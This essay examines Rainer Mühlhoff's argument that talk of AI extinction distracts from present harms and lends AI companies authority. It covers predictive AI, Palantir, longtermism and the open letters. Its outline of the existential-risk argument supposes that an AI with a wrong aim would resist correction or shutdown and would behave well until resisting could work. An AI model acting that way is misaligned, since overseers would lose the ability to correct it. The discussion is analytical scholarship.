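# Rainer Mühlhoff's critique of AI existential risk discourse as distraction and legitimation

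## Who Mühlhoff is and what he argues against

Rainer Mühlhoff is a German philosopher and mathematician who studies artificial intelligence (AI) as a question of power. He criticises public talk of AI as humanity's saviour or destroyer, arguing that it takes attention away from harm AI does now (the distraction claim) and gives the companies building AI authority, importance or moral cover (the legitimation claim). Both claims are about the effects of such talk, so someone could accept them and still believe that AI might wipe out humanity.

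Some of the best-known wording of the critique comes from Mühlhoff's publisher and the organisers of a Berlin digital conference where he spoke in May 2026. In an announcement that Mühlhoff reproduces in *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*, the publisher asks why speculation about "salvation or annihilation through AI" distracts the public from present harm. The organisers ask nearly the same thing in re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*. A publication by the Berlin anti-fascist archive apabiz (2026) includes Mühlhoff's own phrase "schrilles Wechselspiel" (a shrill back-and-forth), which describes how public hype about AI swings between visions of extinction and fantasies of salvation.

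### His post and his books

Mühlhoff is Professor of Ethics and Critical Theories of Artificial Intelligence at Osnabrück University and is also affiliated with the Charité hospital and the Einstein Center Digital Future, both in Berlin. In the subtitle of his 2023 book *Die Macht der Daten* ("The Power of Data"), he calls AI a question of ethics.

*The Ethics of AI: Power, Critique, Responsibility* followed in 2025 from Bristol University Press and is free to read online. It grew out of Mühlhoff's Osnabrück lectures (Mühlhoff, 2025, *New book out now*). The book introduces the concept of "human-aided AI", the idea that AI systems depend on contributions from very large numbers of people, many of whom do not know they are contributing. For example, someone who picks out the traffic lights in a picture puzzle to log in to a website may be labelling data for a machine.

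The book ends with a statement of method. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) writes that "AI is a hype". People now attach the label to projects that went by more technical names ten years ago, he argues, because it sells products and unlocks funding. He wants ethics to begin with critique, which includes tracing how the dominant ideas about AI came about and whose interests prevailed. Only then should it pass judgement and propose regulation. He asks who benefits from a given application, who gains power, who goes unheard and what business model drives it, and has little patience for asking whether it is good or bad in the abstract. In the same spirit, he would rather focus on aligning the companies than on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

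A critic who uses this method will ask where the idea of extinction by AI came from and who gains from it well before asking how likely extinction is. This is a reasonable way to study a public debate, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the danger is real, because a belief can serve powerful interests and still be true.

Mühlhoff became widely known through his book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism"), which Reclam published in July 2025 as a 160-page paperback. According to Mokre's review of the book, its core thesis is that antidemocratic ideologies link the AI companies to the Trump administration. By November 2026 the book had spent 50 weeks on the *Spiegel* paperback bestseller list, counting both the original and an expanded edition of June 2026. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social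 Democrats, gave it the prize "The Political Book 2026" in May. Éditions Agone published a French translation on 11 September. Pluto Press announced an English translation, *AI and the New Fascism*, for November 2026, and the page *At Topoi e.V. in Berlin* on Mühlhoff's website lists it as "out now".

On 8 November 2026 Mühlhoff and the philosopher Barbara Bleisch spent an hour on Swiss television discussing what really threatens us in the AI race. The summary by Mühlhoff (2026), in *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, seems to reflect his answer. It lists the growing entanglement of technology companies with the state, fascist tendencies around influential people in AI, and AI as "Menschensortiertechnologie", a technology for sorting people. It does not list extinction. The term "Menschensortiertechnologie" fits predictive AI, meaning systems that use data about many people to infer unknown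 facts about an individual or to score them.

### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. Heise online's *Missing Link* recounts how the study of such risks became a research field in the early 2000s, with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (closed in 2024) as one of its centres. Mainstream philosophy also discusses the topic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists superintelligence and existential risk among its ten main debates.

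Two kinds of AI system come up constantly in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though some people define it by the share of paid work a system could do. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Popular writing often treats the two as the same (the apabiz text describes AGI as a sort of superintelligence). The distinction matters because most arguments about extinction concern systems well beyond human level.

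Much of the early interest in AI as an existential risk came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason with expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it.

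Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction this century. A donor can pay for a health programme that will certainly save one million people alive today, or for research that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. The expected benefit of the research is

10,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000,000 lives,

so the research comes out ten times better than the health programme. Now let the research lower the probability by one in a billion instead. Its expected benefit falls to 10,000 lives, and the health programme wins by a factor of a hundred. Nobody knows how to measure the difference between a millionth and a billionth here, which is one standard complaint about this style of reasoning. Another is that it counts people who may never exist on a par with people who already do.

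Many critics find perverse a ranking common among longtermists, which places runaway AI above climate change as a threat. Longtermists tend to class climate change as a threat to civilisation and runaway AI as a threat to existence, heise online reports, because an event that kills everyone also prevents all later generations from being born. On this view, most of the future's value can still be realised if a disaster leaves survivors.

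Worry about AI extinction does not depend on longtermism, though. About eight billion people are alive now, so lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation, without counting future people. This argument requires a risk large enough to reduce by that much, so it depends less on moral philosophy and more on how dangerous the technology is.

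### Why AI might be an existential risk

The best-known statement of the danger is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute. Here is an outline of the argument, updated somewhat to reflect how developers now build AI.

1. Developers do not write the aims of a modern AI system into it line by line. They train it, strengthening whatever internal workings produce high-scoring behaviour. A system trained on human ratings may come to aim at pleasing the raters when its makers wanted it to be truthful. The two aims can look identical for as long as the raters are hard to fool.
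2. Greater capability does not repair a wrong aim. Skill at reaching goals can serve nearly any goal, and a more skilful system will pursue the wrong one more effectively.
3. Some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system that people switch off or retrain will not achieve its present aim, and one with more money or computing power usually has a better chance. So a capable system with the wrong aim has a reason to resist correction, and perhaps to behave well until resistance would work.
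4. If the system is far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may fail, and may get no second attempt.

*Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024), a Quillette essay on Bostrom's book, describes one possible outcome in which a superintelligence lets humanity die through neglect, without malice. The essay also presents a common objection, which concedes that doom looks highly likely on Bostrom's premises but holds that the premises are anthropomorphic and that the probability drops once one disputes them. The essay cites Adriana Placani of the University of Lisbon, who in a 2024 paper calls anthropomorphism about AI "a form of hype and fallacy". Mühlhoff also objects to describing AI systems as autonomous agents.

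The objection is weaker than it sounds against the argument set out above. A chess program defends its king without fearing death, because defending the king is necessary to win. Step 3 requires only a system that selects effective means to an end. The objection has some force against step 1, because it is unclear whether training produces systems with stable aims that they pursue over long periods and across many situations. Researchers can test that by experiment. Observing that people like to see minds in machines will not settle it, and neither will the distraction or legitimation claims, which do not address any of the four steps.

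People who accept the argument disagree about what follows. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch and itself critical of these narratives, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people align a superintelligence and then rely on it to solve their other problems, for instance by developing commercially viable fusion power. In the pessimistic one, alignment fails and the possibility of extinction or subjugation outweighs every other concern. Both scenarios assume that such systems are coming, and in both the world's other problems become lower priorities. Mühlhoff's phrase about a shrill back-and-forth refers to this pairing.

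### Three public appeals

From 2023 onwards, the argument that AI poses an existential risk moved from academic discussion to open letters. Mühlhoff's critique covers such letters, though the three best-known differ considerably in how much they would burden AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted independent experts to help draw up shared safety protocols during the pause, and governments to step in if the labs would not pause. More than 1,100 people had signed when Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* appeared. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists among them Elon Musk,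 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The pause letter warned about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control, the risk it is known for. It still annoyed researchers who worked on existing harms. Its first citation was to a 2021 paper co-written by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments, and Popular Science pointed out that none of the paper's concerns centred on AI becoming too powerful.

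On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Noema magazine reported. They proposed no measures. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Of the three appeals, this one fits the legitimation claim most easily, because executives warned that their industry's product might cause human extinction without committing themselves to any action.

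The superintelligence statement of October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute, is much harder to read that way. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. That would stop several companies from pursuing their stated goal, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the initial signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

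Polling released alongside the statement found that about two in three US adults did not want anyone to create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball replied that the statement contained no details on how a ban would work and that enforcing one would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement, arguing that public agreement on a goal gives people a reason to work out the details.

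## How talk of extinction or salvation is said to hide present harms

The distraction claim is roughly that talk of doom or salvation places the stakes in the future, because nobody has yet built the machine that will kill everyone or cure everything. People have limited attention, and politicians and editors have limited time, so, the argument goes, the AI already used in advertising, hiring and policing gets less scrutiny than it should.

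Mühlhoff (2025) makes most of these points himself in *The Ethics of AI*. He describes hype in the form of "doomsday narratives or blue-sky promises of AI solutionism". Solutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems. He also criticises machine ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to make artificial agents behave morally, for distracting from AI's present effects "by projecting potential problems with AI into an imagined future". His wording implies that attention is scarce, and allied critics have argued this directly. Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in Noema in July 2023 that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole public can end up focusing on the same issue.

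Mühlhoff's own explanation is more about how people picture AI. He uses the term "genius AI" for the idea that intelligence sits inside a machine and becomes apparent when we interact with it. He traces the idea to the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. People who picture AI this way look for trouble in machines that respond to them, such as chatbots, robots and perhaps one day a superintelligence, and overlook systems that nobody talks to, such as a scoring system in a data centre. Mühlhoff writes that many troubling uses of AI therefore "dwell in the blind spot of our cultural awareness".

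Mühlhoff's claim is broader than the complaint that headlines about extinction crowd out others. He has the same objection to debates about robot rights and to the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash.

### What predictive AI does

Many of the present harms Mühlhoff wants people to look at involve predictive AI. Companies use it to choose which advertisements and news people see, what terms a bank or insurer offers them, and whether they get a job interview. He writes that the systems sort people "into buckets", which usually affect how the operator treats them. The systems may predict a future event, such as an illness, or infer something the person has kept private, such as a pregnancy or a drug problem. Mühlhoff argues that inferring a private fact can violate what he calls predictive privacy, even if the person has disclosed nothing.

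Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A platform has one million users, and 20,000 of them have told it whether they have ever had depression. The platform also records when everyone logs in and what they click on. One pattern of late-night use turns out to be much more common among people who have had depression:

| | Show the pattern | Do not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
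| Have had depression | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Have not had depression | 1,600 | 14,400 | 16,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |

Of the 4,000 people who show the pattern, 2,400 (60%) have had depression, compared with 10% of those who don't. One user, Anna, has never told the platform anything about her health, but she shows the pattern. This raises the platform's estimate of the chance that she has had depression from 20% to 60%.

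The platform can do the same for all 980,000 users who disclosed nothing. If they behave like the users who did, 196,000 of them will show the pattern. If an employer then asks the platform not to show a job advertisement to anyone with the pattern, all 196,000 will miss it, including 78,400 who never had the illness. The other 117,600 have the illness but never mentioned it.

Anna could not have prevented this by being careful, because the platform learned the pattern from other people. Mühlhoff calls this the "collective enabling of predictive analytics". Deleting the names of the 20,000 people would not have helped her either, since the platform needs only the counts in the table. This is one reason he thinks the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, protects people poorly in such cases. He wants societies to treat predictive privacy as a collective good,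 because one person's discretion achieves little when others give the relevant data away.

The example may understate how often the platform's predictions are wrong, because people who disclose an illness may differ from people who do not. Mühlhoff doubts that more errors would trouble the operator much, since a company that manages very large numbers of people can tolerate errors about some of them if the sorting is profitable on average. He also argues that predictions can help bring about what they predict. For example, someone who loses a job offer because of a predicted risk of drug abuse becomes more likely to develop a drug problem.

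The term "Menschensortiertechnologie" (human-sorting technology) describes systems that sort people into groups. Mühlhoff had already used the idea in the title of a Berlin event in November 2025, "HUMAN-SORTING-MACHINE", listed on his website. One missed advertisement does little harm, but millions of such decisions can divide a society into groups with different chances in life. These groups may have no name, because they can depend on hundreds of data points and need not match a familiar category such as sex or skin colour. Mühlhoff therefore does not think that removing biases can make such systems acceptable. He rejects the idea that automated unequal treatment is fine as long as the predictions are correct.

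That last step goes too far as a general rule. A doctor who uses other patients' records to predict who needs a scan is also sorting people, and most patients would welcome it. Mühlhoff's objection is much stronger when the operator's interests conflict with those of the people being sorted, as they often do in hiring, lending and insurance.

### The human work behind AI

Mühlhoff also thinks the usual picture of AI leaves out the people whose work makes it possible. He defines today's AI as a project to capture human cognitive skills by "tacitly exploiting humans as subcomponents of algorithmic procedures". These people include click-workers who label images and moderate content, often for very low pay, but his idea of human-aided AI also includes ordinary users of search engines and social media. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on about 500 billion words from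 books, forums, websites and other sources without asking the people who wrote them.

People who imagine a doomsday in which a machine outgrows humanity tend to forget how much people contributed to making it. Mühlhoff writes that AI today is much less about surpassing human intelligence than about capturing it. This is a useful correction to the popular image, but a system can do both. AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Exploitation of the people who supplied the data is a good reason to object to how a company built a system, but it doesn't settle how capable the system will become.

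Mühlhoff's category is also very wide, since it includes both content moderators who review violent videos for low pay and users who look up a bus route. He acknowledges that users mostly take part voluntarily and get something useful or enjoyable in return. That is hard to say of the moderators, so the case for calling their work exploitation is much clearer.

### Palantir and the German police

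States use data analysis on their populations too. Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir, lets police combine and search data from different sources. Several German states already use it, according to Brüning's *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (2026). Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, reported that Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia changed their police laws in November 2025 to allow Palantir's software or expand its use.

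In *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* ("A New Operating System of the State", 2026), the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff criticise this development. The title comes from Palantir's description of what it wants to become. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff argue that authorities quickly come to depend on such software, and that it changes police work from within. It makes the work more efficient, but it can do so by removing bureaucratic friction that served as a check on the police. For example, when an officer has to ask another department for a file and give a reason, the request leaves a record and somebody has a chance to refuse it. If the officer can search all the files at once, that chance may disappear.

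In *A New Operating System of the State*, a short English summary of the article, Mühlhoff (2026) names several principles that could gradually erode, including transparency, the separation of powers and purpose limitation. Purpose limitation is the rule that an authority may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff argue that buying from a European company would not solve the problem, because the problem does not depend on where the supplier comes from.

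Other legal writers make more specific objections. Botta (2026) points out in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that police forces merge data about victims, witnesses and bystanders with data about suspects before anyone runs an analysis. He considers the laws that permit this unconstitutional because they set no time limits or threshold for storing the data. Brüning criticises a federal bill that would give investigators new powers of biometric search and automated analysis without requiring a judge's approval.

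Gotham links and searches files, which is different from giving everyone a score, so it is a somewhat imperfect example of predictive AI. The two overlap where software helps determine which patterns count as suspicious, which is one of Brüning's worries. Commercial prediction can also contribute to state power more directly. In February 2026, Ruschemeier wrote about the US immigration agency ICE's announcement that it wanted to use private companies' advertising technology to pursue supposedly illegal immigrants (Verfassungsblog, *Posts by Hannah Ruschemeier*). According to apabiz's *Extrem rechte Perspektiven auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Mühlhoff's book on fascism gives a related warning that automated state exclusion and the AI industry's commercial interests can reinforce each other.

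The Palantir case is quite strong evidence of harm, or at least of serious legal risk, but weak evidence of distraction. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled that automated data analysis seriously interferes with basic rights, and it explained in detail how legislators could limit the interference, especially by restricting which databases the police may include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of this advice. Since the ruling came from the country's highest court, it seems more likely that governments know the objections and want the software anyway than that they are unaware of them.

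### Do warnings of extinction reduce public concern?

Talk of extinction could draw public concern, political attention, research money or moral priority away from present harms. It could affect one of these without the others. For example, a ministry may drop an issue that voters still care about.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is easiest to test by measuring public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's potential benefits. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, those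 who read them should have become less worried about present harms.

The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms, which remained a much greater concern. Participants were especially concerned about biased decisions and job losses, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Sympathy for the doomsayers is unlikely to have swayed the result, since Hoes called their worry "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper.

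This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. Some people who worry about existential risk have drawn a broader conclusion from it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, says that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments do not show that much, because participants read only a few headlines, not several years of coverage, and did not have to decide what a newspaper should cover or how to divide a budget.

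Asking people how much they worry about biased AI is also a poor test of Mühlhoff's version of the argument in particular, because the question itself brings biased AI to mind. He argues that many harms do not come to mind in the first place, and he describes the violation of predictive privacy as largely unrecognised. Researchers could test this by showing people different kinds of news for weeks, then asking an open question about what worries them about AI and counting how many mention anything like Anna's case.

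Even if few people mentioned present harms, doomsday talk might not be the reason. Mühlhoff himself offers other explanations. The systems run out of sight, and each person suffers only a small part of the harm. Well-off users may not know anyone who suffers badly. Most people also think of privacy as control over their own data, so they do not expect a company to infer their secrets from strangers' data. All of this would be true even if nobody talked about extinction. Mühlhoff has identified a real blind spot, but he has not shown how much of it comes from talk about the future.

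### Political agendas

The record of governments is mixed. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until the dispute ended. Mühlhoff recounts this episode and credits ChatGPT with making the mass scraping of data a public issue "as never before". Excitement about a new AI system drew attention to one of the harms he cares about most. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, when extinction was prominent in the news.

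The best example of displacement is the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted a few days later. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. This division of labour is defensible, but it meant that discrimination got less time at the most prominent meeting on AI that year.

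Since then, the pursuit of investment and innovation has done more than talk of extinction to push present harms aside. South Korea, France and India hosted the next summits, and apabiz reports that the international debate has moved from regulation towards competition between countries for investment. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Verfassungsblog records that Ruschemeier criticised a "de-regulatory turn" by the European Commission the next month and saw it as a sign of how strongly a narrative of technical innovation was catching on. In November 2025 she warned that a leaked Commission draft would fundamentally change the cornerstones of data protection law.

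These examples fit Mühlhoff's claim about salvation. Politicians who expect AI to bring growth have a reason to treat privacy and discrimination law as obstacles. The examples fit his claim about doom badly, because people who fear extinction usually want more regulation of AI companies. Critics who focus on the doomsayers may therefore be missing the more powerful distraction, the promise of salvation.

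### Research money

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that prioritising hypothetical existential harms over existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. Her own organisation's grants do not show such a loss. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year), and in August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Over the same period, Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but gave no timetable.

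These figures make an immediate collapse in funding look implausible. A slower effect is still possible, since foundations plan grants months ahead, and such groups might have received even more if fewer donors had worried about extinction. There seems to be no study estimating how much money across the whole field moved from present harms to existential risk. There also seems to be no such study of university posts or journal space, although Mühlhoff believes that debates about conscious machines and moral agency have long distracted many theorists from AI's actual effects.

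### Moral priority

The Rhein-Zeitung's *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) opens with the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity or whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers. The newspaper presents these as alternatives, but extinction could be a real danger and still get more attention than it deserves.

How much attention to give present harms and extinction risk is a moral question as well as a factual one, and it can't be settled by surveys of public concern. Mühlhoff ranks harms by urgency and puts first the applications that "millions of people worldwide are confronted with every minute". There are good reasons for this ranking. The harms are happening to identifiable people, and lawmakers know roughly what they could do about them. Lawmakers can also find out fairly soon whether a measure worked, while someone working to prevent extinction may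 never learn whether the work made any difference.

But urgency also depends on how likely and how bad the competing risk is. Suppose AI has a one-in-a-million chance this century of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and one could reasonably say that extinction gets far too much attention compared with discrimination in hiring. If the chance is one in ten, the expected toll is 800 million, and it is hard to see how talk of extinction could be a distraction. So Mühlhoff needs a separate argument that the risk is small before he can conclude from the neglect of present harms that people should talk less about extinction.

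## How the same talk is said to give AI companies authority

A warning that AI might wipe out humanity sounds like bad publicity for the companies building it. According to the legitimation claim, it helps them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Calling a product "AI" serves somebody's interests, whatever it tells people about the product.
2. People who describe AI systems as autonomous agents lose sight of the companies that own them.
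3. A technology that might destroy humanity looks immensely powerful, and therefore immensely valuable.
4. The people who build it look like the people qualified to manage it.

Mühlhoff argues for the first two points in *The Ethics of AI*. The other two come mostly from critics who share his outlook, though some of his writing points towards both.

### The word "AI" and the autonomous machine

In the manifesto at the end of the book, Mühlhoff denies that "AI" names a definite part of reality. He calls using the word a "performative and invested act". He thinks saying "AI" changes a situation, somewhat as a registrar does by pronouncing a couple married.

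Suppose a job centre buys software that ranks unemployed people by their chances of finding work. The staff may ask who chose the criteria if the supplier calls it automated ranking, but if the supplier calls it AI, they may assume it has information they don't. The same code then gets more deference and probably a higher price. Mühlhoff writes that in many cases people could just say "automation".

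Mühlhoff doesn't think a stricter definition of AI would help, because whoever writes it makes a political decision and presents it as neutral. He would rather choose a concept of AI that helps people question business models and inequality. His argument is convincing about marketing, but it has little bearing on what a system can do, since a program that can break into a bank's computers can do so whatever it is called.

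Mühlhoff also thinks nobody should describe AI systems as autonomous agents. A headline such as "Algorithm rejects 10,000 benefit claims" would leave out the ministry that ordered the algorithm, the company that built it and the person who chose the cut-off score. Mühlhoff wants people to ask whether such actors should be allowed to use the technology this way at all.

Extinction scenarios depend heavily on picturing AI as an agent. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers for the unstated assumptions behind such scenarios. According to them, positions on existential risk treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent, with power-seeking intelligences taking over critical infrastructure or humanity as a whole. In these scenarios the machine is to blame, and the company that developed it plays little part.

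Mühlhoff considers belief in machine agency a metaphysical mistake, but his main objection is that it harms society by supporting the current hype and the people who profit from it. He sees AI as a network of machines, human labour and business interests, and he recommends this view for the criticism it makes possible, not "because it is truer".

Someone who worries about extinction could accept most of this, since the argument for existential risk doesn't require a machine to have a will of its own. Calling something an agent also doesn't have to hide its owner, just as dogs act on their own but their owners are legally liable for bites.

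### From danger to authority

Early in *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff names "corporate rhetorics or AI doomsday narratives" as sources of the false belief that today's AI is mainly about imitating or surpassing human intelligence. This is the closest Mühlhoff comes to saying that talk of doom makes AI look valuable.

Mühlhoff makes a similar argument in his book on fascism, according to Kremers (2026) in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*. In the book, Mühlhoff calls much the same idea as "genius AI" "Lokalismus" (localism). This idea leads tech elites to credit AI with almost magical powers, which they consider good or bad depending on their politics.

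Diez (2026), in *KI und Ideologiekritik*, brings up money, which neither passage mentions. He finds it crazy that a few people can say they are gambling with everyone's survival and receive huge sums for it. He writes that nobody would reward them for experimenting with anthrax or building an atom bomb. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that "corporate-leaning" institutes studying AI hazards help the industry spread speculative talk, though he concedes that existential risk studies are not all alike.

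It is hard to tell whether investors fund AI companies because of the warnings or in spite of them. A company doesn't need to predict catastrophe to attract capital. The chip-maker Nvidia became the world's most valuable company even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly dismissed talk of doom. But Nvidia sells chips to the companies that issue the warnings, so the warnings may indirectly benefit it too.

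Thinking about future AI also doesn't have to feed hype. Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) defends doing so within limits, considering only the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. Critics can check forecasts of that kind, which makes them much less useful for marketing than vague prophecies about superintelligence.

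Heise online's *The grand plan* gives the clearest version of the last part of the argument, that the builders come to look like the right people to manage the danger. It describes power gathering in the hands of the tech elite "under the guise of developing safe AI for the benefit of humanity". Its example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit for safe AI and later became a for-profit company working with Microsoft. Mühlhoff raises a related worry in the manifesto, where he calls for a concept of AI that encourages new voices and warns against one that acts as a gatekeeper and leaves judgement to those with the authority of "really" knowing. He is writing about AI in general there, so reading the passage as a statement about extinction warnings would be a stretch.

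Talk of existential risk can give AI companies a moral justification for their work as well as authority. Grba points out that Bostrom's original 2002 definition counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential disaster. On that definition, permanently giving up advanced AI might be a catastrophe, and a company could present developing AI as a duty to humanity.

But the same way of thinking gives very strong reasons not to hurry. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, and that rushing would bring it forward by ten years. If rushing also raises the probability of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is

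1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 years,

which is a hundred times what the rush gains. Bostrom drew much the same lesson in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, where he argued that safety matters far more than speed. So an executive who accepts this reasoning needs another reason to hurry. The usual one is that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first.

Danger gives AI companies authority only if people also believe that someone will build the technology whatever happens. I think the legitimation claim depends on this belief more than its supporters acknowledge. Without it, people who thought AI was as dangerous as anthrax would naturally want to take it away from private companies. If they think AI will be built anyway, the public can choose only who builds it, and a company that sounds worried may look like the best candidate.

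Some allied critics do attack this belief directly. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* excerpts a December 2025 Noema essay that describes other ways of organising AI. They include Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand that treat data as a collective resource, and modest, locally governed systems for health care or farming. These examples show that societies can use AI without pursuing superintelligence, but not how to stop a company that pursues it anyway.

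### TESCREAL and the new right

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, Mühlhoff turns from what talk about AI does to what powerful people in the industry believe. He takes the term TESCREAL from Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who set it out in a 2024 paper. It covers a group of ideologies:

- Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology.
- Extropians believe that intelligent order in human societies grows exponentially.
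- Singularitarians expect AI that improves itself to bring a sudden break in history.
- Cosmists want to spread intelligence through the universe.
- Rationalists, in this sense of the word, apply probability theory to personal and political decisions.
- Effective altruists and longtermists complete the acronym.

According to Gebru and Torres, the common core is a belief in the superiority of a technological elite.

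Mühlhoff puts AGI at the centre because all these groups refer to it. Mokre explains that rationalists concentrate on its dangers, longtermists on its supposed inevitability and transhumanists on its possibilities. They can agree that AGI is the most important thing anyone could build even if they disagree about whether it will be wonderful or terrible.

In a passage that appears in Naked Capitalism's *Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (2025), Torres argues that the race to build AGI came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, and that its aim was utopia before profit became a major motive. *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), by the philosopher Alice Crary, traces effective altruism to the same circles. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave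 their movement that name, and Ord was already working with Bostrom by 2006.

The connection to the new right is another movement, called neoreaction or the Dark Enlightenment. Thomas Walli (2025), a political scientist at Innsbruck who reviewed Mühlhoff's book, names Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin as the movement's leading thinkers. Both reject democracy and equality, and Yarvin wants to turn the state into a dictatorship run like a company. Mokre explains that in this kind of state, most people would be customers without rights, while wealthy shareholders would vote. Walli notes that Yarvin's admirers include the investor Peter Thiel and Vice-President JD Vance.

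Mühlhoff sees a similar change in automated government. An official who withdraws someone's unemployment benefit has to apply the law to that person's case, and the person can appeal. Predictive AI replaces this with what Mühlhoff calls a "Fallwette", a bet on a case, and he says this turns the citizen into a customer. This seems to me the most interesting part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone in the AI industry having read Yarvin.

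The obvious objection to TESCREAL is that it groups together people who oppose each other. Walli names Marc Andreessen, a powerful technology investor, as one of the people helping Trump. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" and listed existential risk among ideas that demoralise society. So a leading member of the alliance Mühlhoff describes regards warnings of extinction as harmful. Kremers similarly complains that the book confuses neoreaction with cyberlibertarianism, the belief that digital technology should free people from the state. He thinks this confusion leaves the tech elite's move to the right unexplained.

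Mokre also objects that it is unclear who the cosmists are supposed to be (Mühlhoff leaves them out) and that some of the people Gebru and Torres place in the group reject the label. Mokre adds that adherents play only marginal roles in the technology industry and the Trump administration, although their ideas have influenced both.

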